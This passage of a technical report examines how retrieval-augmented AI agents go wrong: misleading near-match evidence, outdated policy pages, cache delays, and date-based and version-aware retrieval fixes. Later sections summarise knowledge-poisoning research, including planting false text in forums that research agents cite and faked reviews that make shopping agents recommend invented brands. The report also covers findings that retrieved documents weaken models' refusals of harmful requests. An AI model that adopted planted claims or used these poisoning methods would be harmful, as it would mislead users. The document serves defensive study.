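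The full experiment covered three models and four benchmarks, with 100 questions from each benchmark. For every question, another model wrote a variant that kept most of the wording but had a different answer. The researchers created ten documents about the variant, which competed with the ordinary search results for ten places. Each agent answered the original question three times with the added documents and three times without.

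Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the drop was clearly larger than chance in six of them. Tongyi's accuracy fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the XBench benchmark, where it gave the neighbouring answer in 27% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 74.3% to 71.0% on the same questions. This may be partly because Tongyi opened the added documents more often. In a sample of 100 runs each, Tongyi opened at least one added document in 74 runs and Gemini in two. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one run it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

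Human reviewers could confirm only 34 of 40 sampled neighbouring answers as correct, so some of the supposedly true evidence may have been false. But all 40 were wrong for the original question, so the experiment still shows that agents carry over answers that don't fit. Ten documents about one variant is an artificially high number, but a policy index already contains documents that almost match a question. A customer who asks how long she has to report a cracked kettle may get the 14-day limit for returning an unwanted one.

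The position of evidence may matter too. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues found that the models of the time used information at the beginning or end of a long context better than information in the middle. *Lazy Grounding* has newer data on whether it matters when an agent sees a misleading document during a run. Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer for 9% of questions when the document appeared early, 10% when it appeared in the middle and 15% when it appeared late. With 100 questions in each group, the difference could be chance. These results neither confirm nor refute the older finding, because they concern the order of searches rather than the position of a passage within one long text. A team can test its own system by shuffling the passages and checking whether the answers change.

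### When retrieval improves accuracy

Retrieval helps when the gains from good evidence outweigh the losses from bad evidence. A simple model makes this precise. Let

- a be the model's accuracy without retrieval,
- r the chance that the retrieved evidence is right,
- g the chance of a correct answer when the evidence is right,
- s the chance that an answer which would have been correct without retrieval survives wrong evidence.

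If the evidence is right, the answer is correct with probability g. If it is wrong, the answer is correct only if the model would have been correct anyway and the wrong evidence doesn't change its answer, which has probability as. Together this gives

accuracy with retrieval = rg + (1 − r)as

Retrieval improves accuracy if this is greater than a:

rg + (1 − r)as > a

r(g − as) > a(1 − s)

r > a(1 − s) / (g − as)

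The last step assumes that g is greater than as, meaning that the model does better with right evidence than with wrong evidence. Take a = 0.80, g = 0.98 and s = 0.60 as illustrative values:

r > (0.80 × 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.48) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

A model that is already right 80% of the time would therefore gain from retrieval only if the evidence were right for more than 64% of questions. The next table shows how this threshold changes with a and s, with g fixed at 0.98.

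| Chance that a correct answer survives wrong evidence (s) | Threshold for r if a = 0.20 | Threshold for r if a = 0.80 | Threshold for r if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% | 64% | 93% |
| 0.15 | 18% | 79% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 81% | 97% |

The lower two rows roughly match Jeripity Venkata's results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the model's own answer in the conversation. The match is loose because some of the models' original answers were wrong. The columns matter more for the retailer. A model has little chance of guessing one shop's refund rules, so a is low and even mediocre retrieval raises accuracy. For general knowledge, such as whether a kettle needs descaling, a is high and a poor search can easily lower accuracy.

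The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate without retrieval on the questions where retrieval succeeds and on those where it fails. In practice, the model and retrieval may fail on the same obscure questions. Suppose the model's overall accuracy without retrieval is still 80%, but its accuracy is only 50% on the questions where the evidence is wrong. The threshold then rises from 64% to about 74%, because more of the good evidence goes to questions the model would have answered correctly without it.

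The formula also assumes that wrong evidence never turns a wrong answer into a right one, but it sometimes can. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at 44.7% without documents and 63.0% with documents they had falsified, presumably because the altered documents still contained useful information. Finally, accuracy counts every error equally and treats a refusal as an error, although a wrong promise of a refund costs the retailer more than passing the customer to a colleague.

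### Effects on safety behaviour

Retrieved documents can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. Eight models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving more unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

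Harmful documents could not explain most of this increase, since 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. With these sets alone, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. The corresponding rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of these cases, the models had either used harmless information in harmful ways or added information from outside the documents, despite being instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

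*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found that a single document was enough to change the behaviour of some models. Better retrieval gave no protection, as raising recall@5 from 16.8% to 49.7% did not restore the original level of safety. On 250 harmless prompts, retrieval made no significant difference.

Later work only partly replicates the finding about harmless documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five small models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. All five gave the most harmful answers when one of the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers at roughly the same rate as without documents or less often, and one did so slightly more often. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. It ranked third of five for safety without documents and last with them, so a safety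 test of the model alone would have been misleading. Random documents produced the fewest harmful answers, which suggests that a longer context isn't enough to weaken the safeguards. Some of that apparent safety came from models reporting that the documents lacked the information rather than refusing on principle.

Relevance also mattered in an experiment that gave models web pages along with harmful requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, rated the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an irrelevant page and 2.25 with a relevant page that warned against the act. With a relevant page, scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by about 0.4 and 0.6 for two Gemini models.

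The evidence supports a real effect, but its size depends heavily on the model, and newer models may differ. A retailer that sells cleaning products or tools should repeat its refusal tests with the relevant product pages in the context, because a supplier's results for the model alone may not hold once those pages are added.

### Declining, checking citations and answering twice

Abstention, in which the system declines to answer, is the most direct remedy for insufficient evidence. Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from their sufficiency check and the language model's estimate of its own confidence. The system declined whenever the predicted risk exceeded a threshold. Among the questions it did answer, the share answered correctly rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though in one combination of model and test set the sufficiency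 check added nothing to the confidence estimate. A company can set a strict threshold for promises of money and a looser one for advice on descaling kettles.

A system that declines everything never gives a wrong answer, so a team has to measure unnecessary refusals as well as missed ones. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, proposes measuring the share of refusals that were justified and the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent refused. It also recommends checking each step of a run, not just the final answer.

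A citation check tests whether the passage cited for a claim supports it. This catches invented claims but not false documents, since a false passage fully supports an answer copied from it. Whether the check catches lazy grounding depends on how it states the claim. The answer passes if the check only looks for the number 108 in the passage about Hong Kong, but testing the full sentence "108 new academic staff joined in 2024" shows that the year doesn't match. The support agent should likewise check "customers have 14 days to report damage to a kettle" rather than "14 days".

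*Lazy Grounding* tested a simpler version of this idea, a prompt instructing the agent to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. With GPT-5 mini on XBench, the prompt reduced adoption of the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3%. But accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so many of the avoided errors must have been replaced by other wrong answers.

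The model can also answer both with and without the documents, and the system can compare the results. If the answers differ, the system can search again, decline to answer or ask a person. Chen and colleagues tested a variant that needs only one prompt. The model wrote down the answer implied by the document, then its own answer, then the premise behind any conflict, and finally a decision. On 2,250 questions with falsified documents, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.0% to 78.1%. A plain instruction to override the document when it conflicts with established facts achieved about two-thirds of that gain, reaching 73.5%.

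The longer procedure helped most when the falsified text contained a swapped name or a logical contradiction, and made no clear difference when dates were changed. Gemini had also written the falsified documents, which may have affected its results. On three Claude models, the improvement was only 2.2 to 4.6 points. The model also had the document in its context when it gave its own answer, so the two answers were not independent. A true comparison needs a separate call without the documents, which adds cost and delay.

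Even then, a disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. The models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment resisted false sentences more often when they stated their own answer first, but the experiment included no true corrections, which the same habit could also make a model reject. For the retailer's own refund rules, the answer without documents is little more than a guess about shops in general, so a disagreement is almost no evidence about whether the policy page is right. The comparison is more useful for general product advice, where the model has often learned the right answer and a bad passage can lead it to give a wrong one.

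## Keeping outdated documents from overriding correct answers

Suppose the retailer extends its deadline for reporting damage from 30 to 60 days, but the old policy page stays in the index. When a customer asks how long she has to report a cracked kettle, both pages match her question almost equally well, because only the number of days differs. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why similarity search cannot choose between versions. If the customer asks "Is it still 30 days?", keyword search will favour the old page.

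A high similarity score between two embeddings doesn't show whether a new statement repeats a stored one or replaces it. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured the cosine similarity of 98 pairs of statements. Contradictory pairs averaged 0.81 and duplicates 0.80, because replacing one value changes a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Only 22 pairs were contradictions, so the exact averages mean little, but they still show that a system can't use similarity alone to distinguish the two cases.

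### How an outdated document changes a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often old documents mislead models that already know the right answer. Its dataset contains 317 verified reversals, in which an official source changed its position: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies. Each case has a question, a current answer, an old answer and a dated statement supporting each answer.

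Stale-document poisoning occurs when a model answers correctly without retrieval but not after it receives the outdated statement. No one has to plant anything false. For each model, the researchers calculated

poisoning rate = (questions answered correctly alone but not with the outdated statement) / (questions answered correctly alone)

The main comparison used medical questions and two small open models. The neutral prompt gave the year of the documentation and the old recommendation, then the question. Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of the 53 answers it had got right, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% of 51. Adding an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction turned 19 right answers into wrong ones and corrected none.

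A label could do similar damage even without the instruction. Describing the old statement as the "most current" documentation raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, though Llama's rose only from 30% to 34%. A developer who puts "latest policy" above every retrieved passage may therefore make an expired one more persuasive.

The effect varied by subject. On platform policies, the closest match to a refund policy, changing from neutral wording to the label and instruction raised the rate from 15% to 42% for Llama and from 41% to 54% for Qwen. In law, Llama's rate rose only from 17% to 20%. Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers, more than the 8B version, but only 17% of its correct software answers.

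The same instruction worked well when the statement was current. Six open models then answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, and no correct answer became wrong. The instruction therefore suits the retailer only while its policy pages are up to date.

GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the subject, but it abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%) when shown an outdated statement. It also lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, two of 18 in software and two of 15 on platform policies, though the software and policy samples are too small for a reliable rate. Ahmed and colleagues don't state outright which prompt this test used. Their other headline rates come from the prompt with the instruction, so this test probably used it too, and its results shouldn't be compared with the 30% and 37% for neutral wording.

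These experiments measure how easily an old document misleads a model, but not how often this happens in use. Each model received one short statement, whereas a real search often returns the current page as well. The definition also excludes most wrong answers about the retailer's own rules, since a model can rarely answer questions about them correctly without retrieval.

Relying on the model's training instead of retrieved documents doesn't solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models without documents. The models answered 88–100% of questions correctly when the medical guidance had changed long ago, but only 61–90% when it had changed recently. The questions about recent changes may also have been harder for other reasons.

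### Publication dates and periods of validity

Readers can't tell from a publication date alone whether a document still applies. A refund policy from 2022 may still be in force, while one from January may have ended in March. To test whether models can make this distinction, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date. They showed the model the same old evidence twice, changing only the supposed date of the question, so that the evidence was still valid on the first date but not on the second. The model had to choose between the old and the current answer.

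The researchers measured

applicability gap = (share of old answers while the evidence was valid) − (share of old answers after it had expired)

A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored the change of date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
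| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the current one in just six and seven of the 50 cases. Once the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50 cases. The small models improved much less.

The result for dates alone is weak partly because dates leave out information the model needs. A statement from 2015 and a question from 2024 don't show whether the recommendation changed in between, so the model has to know this already. The strong result comes from a multiple-choice test with 50 items and two model families, and an agent writing free text among many other passages may do worse. Even so, it supports the easy precaution of adding a sentence such as "This deadline applied until 28 February 2026" to any expired page that has to stay searchable.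 The sentence has to appear in every passage cut from the page, because the model may see only one of them.

A further experiment suggests why an explicit end date helps. In 20 cases for each large model, the researchers copied the model's internal representation of the question's date from one prompt into the other, and the preferred answer changed with it. Some of the same network components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare two values, which works only if the prompt contains both.

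Asking a model to identify outdated documents can be unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the documentation, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly without the documentation. A warning from the model has no effect unless the surrounding program acts on it.

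### Ranking newer documents higher

A system can also use dates before passing anything to the model. Methods range from favouring newer documents to removing replaced facts from the search. Stricter methods give more protection but depend more on accurate records. Researchers have tested these methods on different data, so their scores can't be compared directly.

The simplest option adds a date to the ranking. Ahmed and colleagues re-ranked the top four results with the formula

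score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Recency is the document's year, scaled from 0 (the oldest in the index) to 1 (the newest). Replacement is 1 if the text explicitly signals that something has been superseded, and 0 otherwise. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. Three of the four reductions were clearly larger than chance would explain, but the poisoning rates remained between 53% and 61%.

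Without dates, the effect ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 1.1. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, so it did worse than ordinary search. Dates can easily be wrong, for example if software stamps every file with the day it was copied to a new server. The formula also uses only the year, so it would give the retailer's January and March policies the same recency score.

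Other formulas reduce a document's score as it ages. *FRESCO* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds a time score to relevance, while a baseline in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) multiplies relevance by

2^(−(age in days / 365)²)

A document keeps half its score after one year, about 6% after two and 0.2% after three. An undated document gets the average weight of the dated ones. This scoring may suit news, but a three-year-old refund rule that still applies would lose almost all its score, and an undated copy of an expired rule could rank above it.

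Xu scores documents by both their age and their period of validity. By default, the time score of a valid document halves every 30 days, while an expired document always scores 0.05. After about 130 days, a valid document therefore has a lower time score than an expired one. A company should switch off the age penalty for documents that don't become outdated through age alone.

Xu tested date-based ranking on an artificial collection of 60 company policies with four versions each. For questions about the current rule, plain search put an outdated version first 35% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the score included time. Adding source authority and links between documents raised the rate to 13.3%, apparently because the more authoritative documents were often older. The test used invented text, keyword-based similarity and a single random seed, so the size of the improvement may not carry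 over to real files.

Newer text can also be wrong or irrelevant. Xu added recent chat messages with false values to some topics. Even the best method gave the correct policy for only 71% of the about 20 questions on those topics. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) cautions that sorting all candidates by recency can make the results less relevant. For example, a new notice about holiday opening hours could push the refund rule out of the context.

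More accurate document dates may help more than a better ranking formula. *TimelyRAG* (2026) tested retrieval from documents with overlapping versions. Keyword search scored 0.15 with dates added to the query, and a language model that re-ranked the results using their dates reached 0.19. Keyword search filtered by perfectly accurate dates scored 0.33. No deployed system has perfect dates for every document, but a retailer can come close for the few dozen pages that set its refund terms.

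### Linking the versions of a document

Version-aware retrieval records which documents are versions of one another, then searches only the right version. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) does this with a graph, a network of linked records. A language model reads the first pages of each file to find its title and version. The system then groups the versions, puts them in order and stores their passages with the version number attached. It also compares consecutive versions line by line and records the differences, including changes that no changelog mentions.

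Another model call classifies each question as being about the content of a version, the list of versions or a change between them. For a question about content, the system searches only the relevant version. It can add a new version without reprocessing the old ones.

In a test of 100 questions about 34 software documents, VersionRAG with DeepSeek-R1 70B answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG. It correctly answered all 20 questions about a particular version, while plain RAG answered 11. The advantage depended on the model, because VersionRAG uses it to label files and interpret questions as well as to write answers. With Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG scored only 55% overall and plain RAG 47%. Even with the larger model, VersionRAG correctly answered only six out of ten questions about unannounced changes.

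Software manuals usually have a version number on the first page, but a retailer's policy may have no number and just be called "Returns FINAL new". The latest version also isn't always the one in force. If the retailer publishes a 60-day return policy on 10 February that takes effect on 1 March, a system that always picks the latest version will give customers the longer deadline too early. A version graph therefore also needs start and end dates.

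### Storing when each fact applies

A single page can contain rules that change at different times, so some systems attach dates to individual facts. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NUGGETINDEX*, split documents into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. Every fact has a period of validity [start, end) and a status, which is active, deprecated or contested. For a question about time t, the system searches only active facts with

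start ≤ t < end

In the retailer's index, the 30-day rule would expire on 1 March and the 60-day rule would take effect that day. The filter runs before ranking, so an expired rule can't rank above the current one by matching the question more closely.

Finding the dates is the hard part. NuggetIndex takes a fact's start date from expressions such as "since 2019" or, if there are none, from the document's own date. It leaves the end date open unless the text gives one, the fact disappears from a later revision, or at least two sources support a newer value. In a test against known dates, the start date was right 87% of the time, but the system detected only 67% of the end dates, and a fact stays active after it expires if its end date is missed.

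The two-source requirement protects against a single mistaken document, but it suits a retailer badly because the official policy page is often the only source for a new deadline. Without a revision history, the system could mark both the old and new deadlines as contested, although the company has decided which one applies. An update to the official page should therefore be enough to end the old rule.

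Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the system on questions about facts that had changed over time, taken from Wikipedia's revision history. Of the relevant facts that appeared in the answers, 93.1% were valid at the time in question, compared with 84.0% for ordinary passage search. The share of answers with inconsistent facts fell from 16.1% to 7.2%. They claim this came with no loss of recall, but in their results, recall among the top 20 fell from 0.497 to 0.343. The filter also removes useful facts, which could leave the support agent without any rule to cite.

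Cruder filters reduced recall far more. Keeping only documents dated within 180 days of the time in question cut it to 0.002, and indexing only the latest version of each document cut it to zero. The test favours systems that keep history, so a system that answers only questions about current rules would lose less. Zerhoudi and colleagues couldn't properly test the status labels because only 84 of the 69,903 facts were deprecated.

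### Removing replaced facts from the search

The strictest option retires the old value as soon as a new one arrives. Yadav's system, MemStrata, stores a statement as a subject, a relation and a value where it can. "The deadline for reporting damage is 30 days" becomes

(deadline for reporting damage, is, 30 days)

If a later statement has the same subject and relation as a stored record but a different value, the system closes the old record and links it to the new one. This rule doesn't use similarity. The system then searches only open records, so the old value never reaches the model.

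Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 artificial changes: 30 mostly to function names, and 20 each to settings, software versions and programming interfaces. The old and new sentences differed only in the value. When the model had to answer, ordinary RAG gave the old value for 15–40% of questions, depending on the type of change. MemStrata gave it for 3% of questions in the first group and none in the other three. When the model could decline, ordinary RAG gave the old value for only 5–30% of questions but left many unanswered.

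Yadav is the sole author and works at MemStrata.dev, which develops the product. All results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and the samples are small. If the true error rate were 14%, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 independent cases would still be about 5% (0.86²⁰), so a result of zero out of 20 doesn't rule out a rate that high.

The comparison also gave ordinary RAG little chance of answering correctly, because only the order in which the statements arrived showed which value was current, and the baseline didn't use that order. Yadav concludes that RAG's design makes the error unavoidable, but the test only shows this for RAG without dates or labels. An earlier version of the test labeled old statements "[OUTDATED]". Removing the label lowered the accuracy of RAG with a re-ranker by 14 points, so this simple label had helped.

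MemStrata reliably matched old and new statements in 97% of the function-name cases but in only about 44% of the free-text cases. It scored 0.62 on free text, compared with 0.74 for RAG with a re-ranker. Yadav left the free-text test out of the main results because it mostly measured how well the system extracted facts.

Extraction errors can also retire a fact that still applies. If the retailer adds "For partner items, the deadline is 14 days" and the extractor drops the first three words, the 14-day rule replaces the 60-day deadline for everything. The order in which documents arrive can also cause errors. If the system rereads an old policy file after a backup, the 30-day rule arrives last and looks like the newest. *When Old Facts Return* tests a version of such a memory with a guard against bringing back retired values. A guard also has to allow real reversals, since the retailer might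 return to a 30-day deadline.

Removing outdated facts is most reliable when the system doesn't have to extract them from prose. The retailer could keep its deadlines in a small table, with one row for each combination of rule, product type and seller, and generate the policy page from it. Changing a row would then retire exactly one deadline.

### Caches and indexing delays

A correct policy file doesn't help if the agent reads an older copy. Many companies update their index on a schedule, so a change made on Monday morning may not appear in search results until Tuesday. An update can also leave old text behind. Xu's system retires an old passage when a new one has the same document and position number. If the old page had ten passages and the new one has eight, this step alone leaves the last two old passages searchable. It is safer to remove every passage of the old version from the current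 index when the new version goes live.

Systems also store earlier results to save time and money. A semantic cache reuses a stored result when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. It can therefore return "30 days" after the index has changed, without searching at all. Most caches limit this with an expiry time, after which they discard the stored result. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) measures the problem with

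stale error rate = (cache hits whose source page has changed since storage) / (all cache hits)

In the paper, a page counts as changed whenever its digital fingerprint changes, even if the edit doesn't affect the answer, as with a new footer. One of the compared methods halves the expiry time when a question contains a time-related word. That wouldn't necessarily help the retailer, because "How long do I have to report a crack?" may contain no word that the system recognises as time-related.

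Index and cache delays add up. Suppose the retailer changes its policy at 9 a.m. on Monday, the index updates at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, and the cache keeps answers for 24 hours. An answer stored just before the update can remain in use until 2 a.m. on Wednesday, 41 hours after the change. The retailer has to update the index before clearing the cache, because a cache cleared on Monday would fill up again from the old index. Conversations in progress may still contain the old passage, so the agent should check the deadline again before it refuses or issues a refund. Data from tools can be out of date too, for example when an order lookup returns yesterday's delivery status.

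### When to keep old versions

Deleting every old policy would make some questions impossible to answer. Suppose the 60-day deadline applies only to orders placed on or after 1 March. A customer who ordered a kettle on 20 February and reports a crack 45 days after delivery falls under the old rule. The agent has to look up the order date, then search for the policy that applied on that date.

Xu's test included 60 questions about the value of a policy on a past date. Accuracy was 1.7% with plain search and 71.7% when the ranking used the date in question. In a deployed system, the agent also has to work out the right date, which could be the date of the order, delivery or complaint. The policy should specify which date applies.

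Old versions are also needed to investigate mistakes. Databases can store both when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. If the 60-day rule took effect on 1 March but didn't reach the index until 3 March, investigators can use these dates to see why the agent quoted 30 days on 2 March. MemStrata keeps the dates between which retired facts were valid, although Yadav didn't test questions about the past.

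The retailer can keep current and past versions in separate indexes, or in one index with a mandatory date filter. By default, the agent should see only the rules in force today. It should search older rules only when it has a specific date, and those passages should be labeled with the period in which the rules applied.

### A maintenance routine

None of these methods works without someone who knows when a rule has changed. For a retailer, a workable routine has five steps.

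1. Give every policy document a named owner, an identifier, a start date and, if known, an end date. Also set a review date. When the review date passes, the system should alert the owner rather than hide the page, because a page that is overdue for review may still be correct.

2. When a rule changes, have the owner enter the end date of the old version and the start date of the new one. The owner should also search for copies of the old rule in help articles, email templates and partner documents. An old FAQ can cause the same error as an old policy.

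3. On the start date, index the new version, remove all passages of the old one from the current index, and clear the caches, in that order. Then ask the agent a question about the change and check the answer.

4. Add the change to a permanent test set. Each entry should contain the question, the old answer, the new answer and the date of the change. It should also include a question about a date before the change, for which the old answer is correct.

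5. Run the test set after every change to the documents, index, model or prompt. Count old answers separately from other errors, since they point to a specific cause. Some runs should include the outdated page on purpose, with and without its end date, to find out what the agent does when the filters fail.

The test set needs enough changes to be informative. By the same calculation as for MemStrata, a system that makes no errors on 50 independent changes could still have a true error rate of about 6%, and one that makes none on 100 could have a rate of about 3%. A small retailer that hasn't changed that many rules can add test cases with invented changes, as Yadav did, but should phrase them like its real policy pages, with exceptions and several numbers in one paragraph.

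## Keeping planted falsehoods out of the evidence

Suppose the retailer lets its support agent search customer reviews and a public product forum as well as the policy files. A stranger posts a comment claiming that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle in order 4471. The comment gives the agent no orders, as an indirect prompt injection would, and it was never true, unlike an expired policy page. This is knowledge poisoning, and it works only under two conditions. The system has to retrieve the planted text, and the model has to adopt its claim. If the model would never make the false claim on its own, then

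P(false claim in the answer) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The last factor is the chance that the model adopts the claim once the text is in its context. A defence can lower either factor.

### PoisonedRAG and its assumptions

*PoisonedRAG*, a 2025 paper by Zou and colleagues, describes an attacker who chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus. Each text has to match the question closely enough for the retriever to return it, and state the false answer convincingly enough for the model to repeat it (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Security of Deep Research Agents*). Five texts per question were enough to succeed more than 90% of the time, according to *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026). On Natural Questions, the rate was 97%. A large corpus offers little protection, because the model only receives the passages that match best.

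Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on a system that used GPT-3.5 Turbo and retrieved 50 passages per question. The attack succeeded on 67% of questions from Natural Questions, 64% from MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine queries, and 87% from HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several articles. These rates may be lower than in the original paper partly because the five planted texts were retrieved alongside up to 45 others.

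PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker knows the question and can write to the corpus. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes write access as an unrealistic assumption for many private or curated collections. A stranger would need an employee's account to change the retailer's policy folder. But customers write the reviews, and partner companies write their own product descriptions, so an agent that is well protected when it answers from the policy folder can still be exposed when it answers from reviews or product descriptions.

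### Public pages that agents keep finding

When an agent searches the web, it writes its own queries, so an attacker can't know them in advance, and the search engine may never show a newly created page. But anyone can add a comment to a forum thread that already ranks highly, so an attacker can plant a falsehood there.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this gives an attacker a usable target. They ran 176 questions through three open-source deep-research agents, which search the web many times and write a report with citations. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing antivirus software. For each page, the researchers calculated

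recurrence = (questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved the page) / (all questions on the topic)

Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, mostly from the forum site Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same product-comparison video for 11 questions. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. Another agent, STORM, had 48 recurring user-written pages on cancelling a contract with the internet provider Comcast, but only one on weight-loss supplements.

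The researchers then simulated an attack without changing any live page. They intercepted the search results and edited the short preview of one frequently retrieved page, adding about 13 words that promoted an invented product or business.

| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the text | Reports naming the invented product, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
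| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the other two multiplied together. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but the results show that this range is the middle column. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports contained the invented product name. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, but included the name in only about half of those reports.

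The effect was weaker with longer pages but did not disappear. When the agents read whole forum threads, a longer planted passage made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, yet 30–53% of reports from agents that received it named the product. The topic made a larger difference. Among runs that received the text, an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, but there were few runs per topic.

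All three agents used GPT-4o mini, an older and small model. Naming a product is also a weaker outcome than recommending it first. The simulation left out moderators, who might delete a real comment before a search engine indexes it. For commercial systems, the researchers could examine only citations. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had tested a complete poisoning attack on a commercial research product.

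After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that people were already planting falsehoods, and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then asked Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. It received the planted text in 99 runs and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10% of the total).

Luo and colleagues add that a false page read early in a run can redirect the agent's later searches, and so affect evidence the attacker never touched.

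### False claims that appear to have support

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation published fake reviews and rankings of a fitness tracker that didn't exist, and several chatbots then recommended it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as the motivation for HAE-GEO, a test of how agents handle such evidence once they have found it. The test environment contained 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones about invented brands. Ten agents answered the same 120 shopping questions in three versions of this environment. The planted pages made the same false claims in each version, but stated them outright in the first, worked them into ordinary-looking reviews and guides in the second, and added apparent support, such as ratings and certificates, in the third.

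The researchers counted an agent as fooled if it had seen a planted page and its final answer presented the invented brand favourably, even if only as "worth considering". Each agent ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that warned about manipulated content. The table shows results for four of the agents and the average over all ten, with the ordinary prompt first.

| Agent | Bare claim | Claim within a review or guide | Claim with apparent support |
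|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% / 17% | 39% / 20% | 52% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% / 33% | 48% / 49% | 47% / 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% / 11% | 32% / 24% | 36% / 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60% / 36% | 59% / 43% | 69% / 60% |
| Average of ten agents | 43% / 29% | 48% / 36% | 51% / 39% |

The false claims were more effective on average when they appeared to have support, though not for every agent. The percentages for single agents appear to come from about 60 runs each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The agents also became worse at explaining what was wrong with the evidence. With the ordinary prompt, their average score for recognising unreliable evidence fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2 between the first and third versions.

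The warning made agents check more. In about 17% of runs, up from 2%, an agent searched for independent information about the brand and opened a new page that the researchers hadn't planted. Agents checked equally often in all three versions, but they failed more often in the third because what they found was less likely to change their recommendation.

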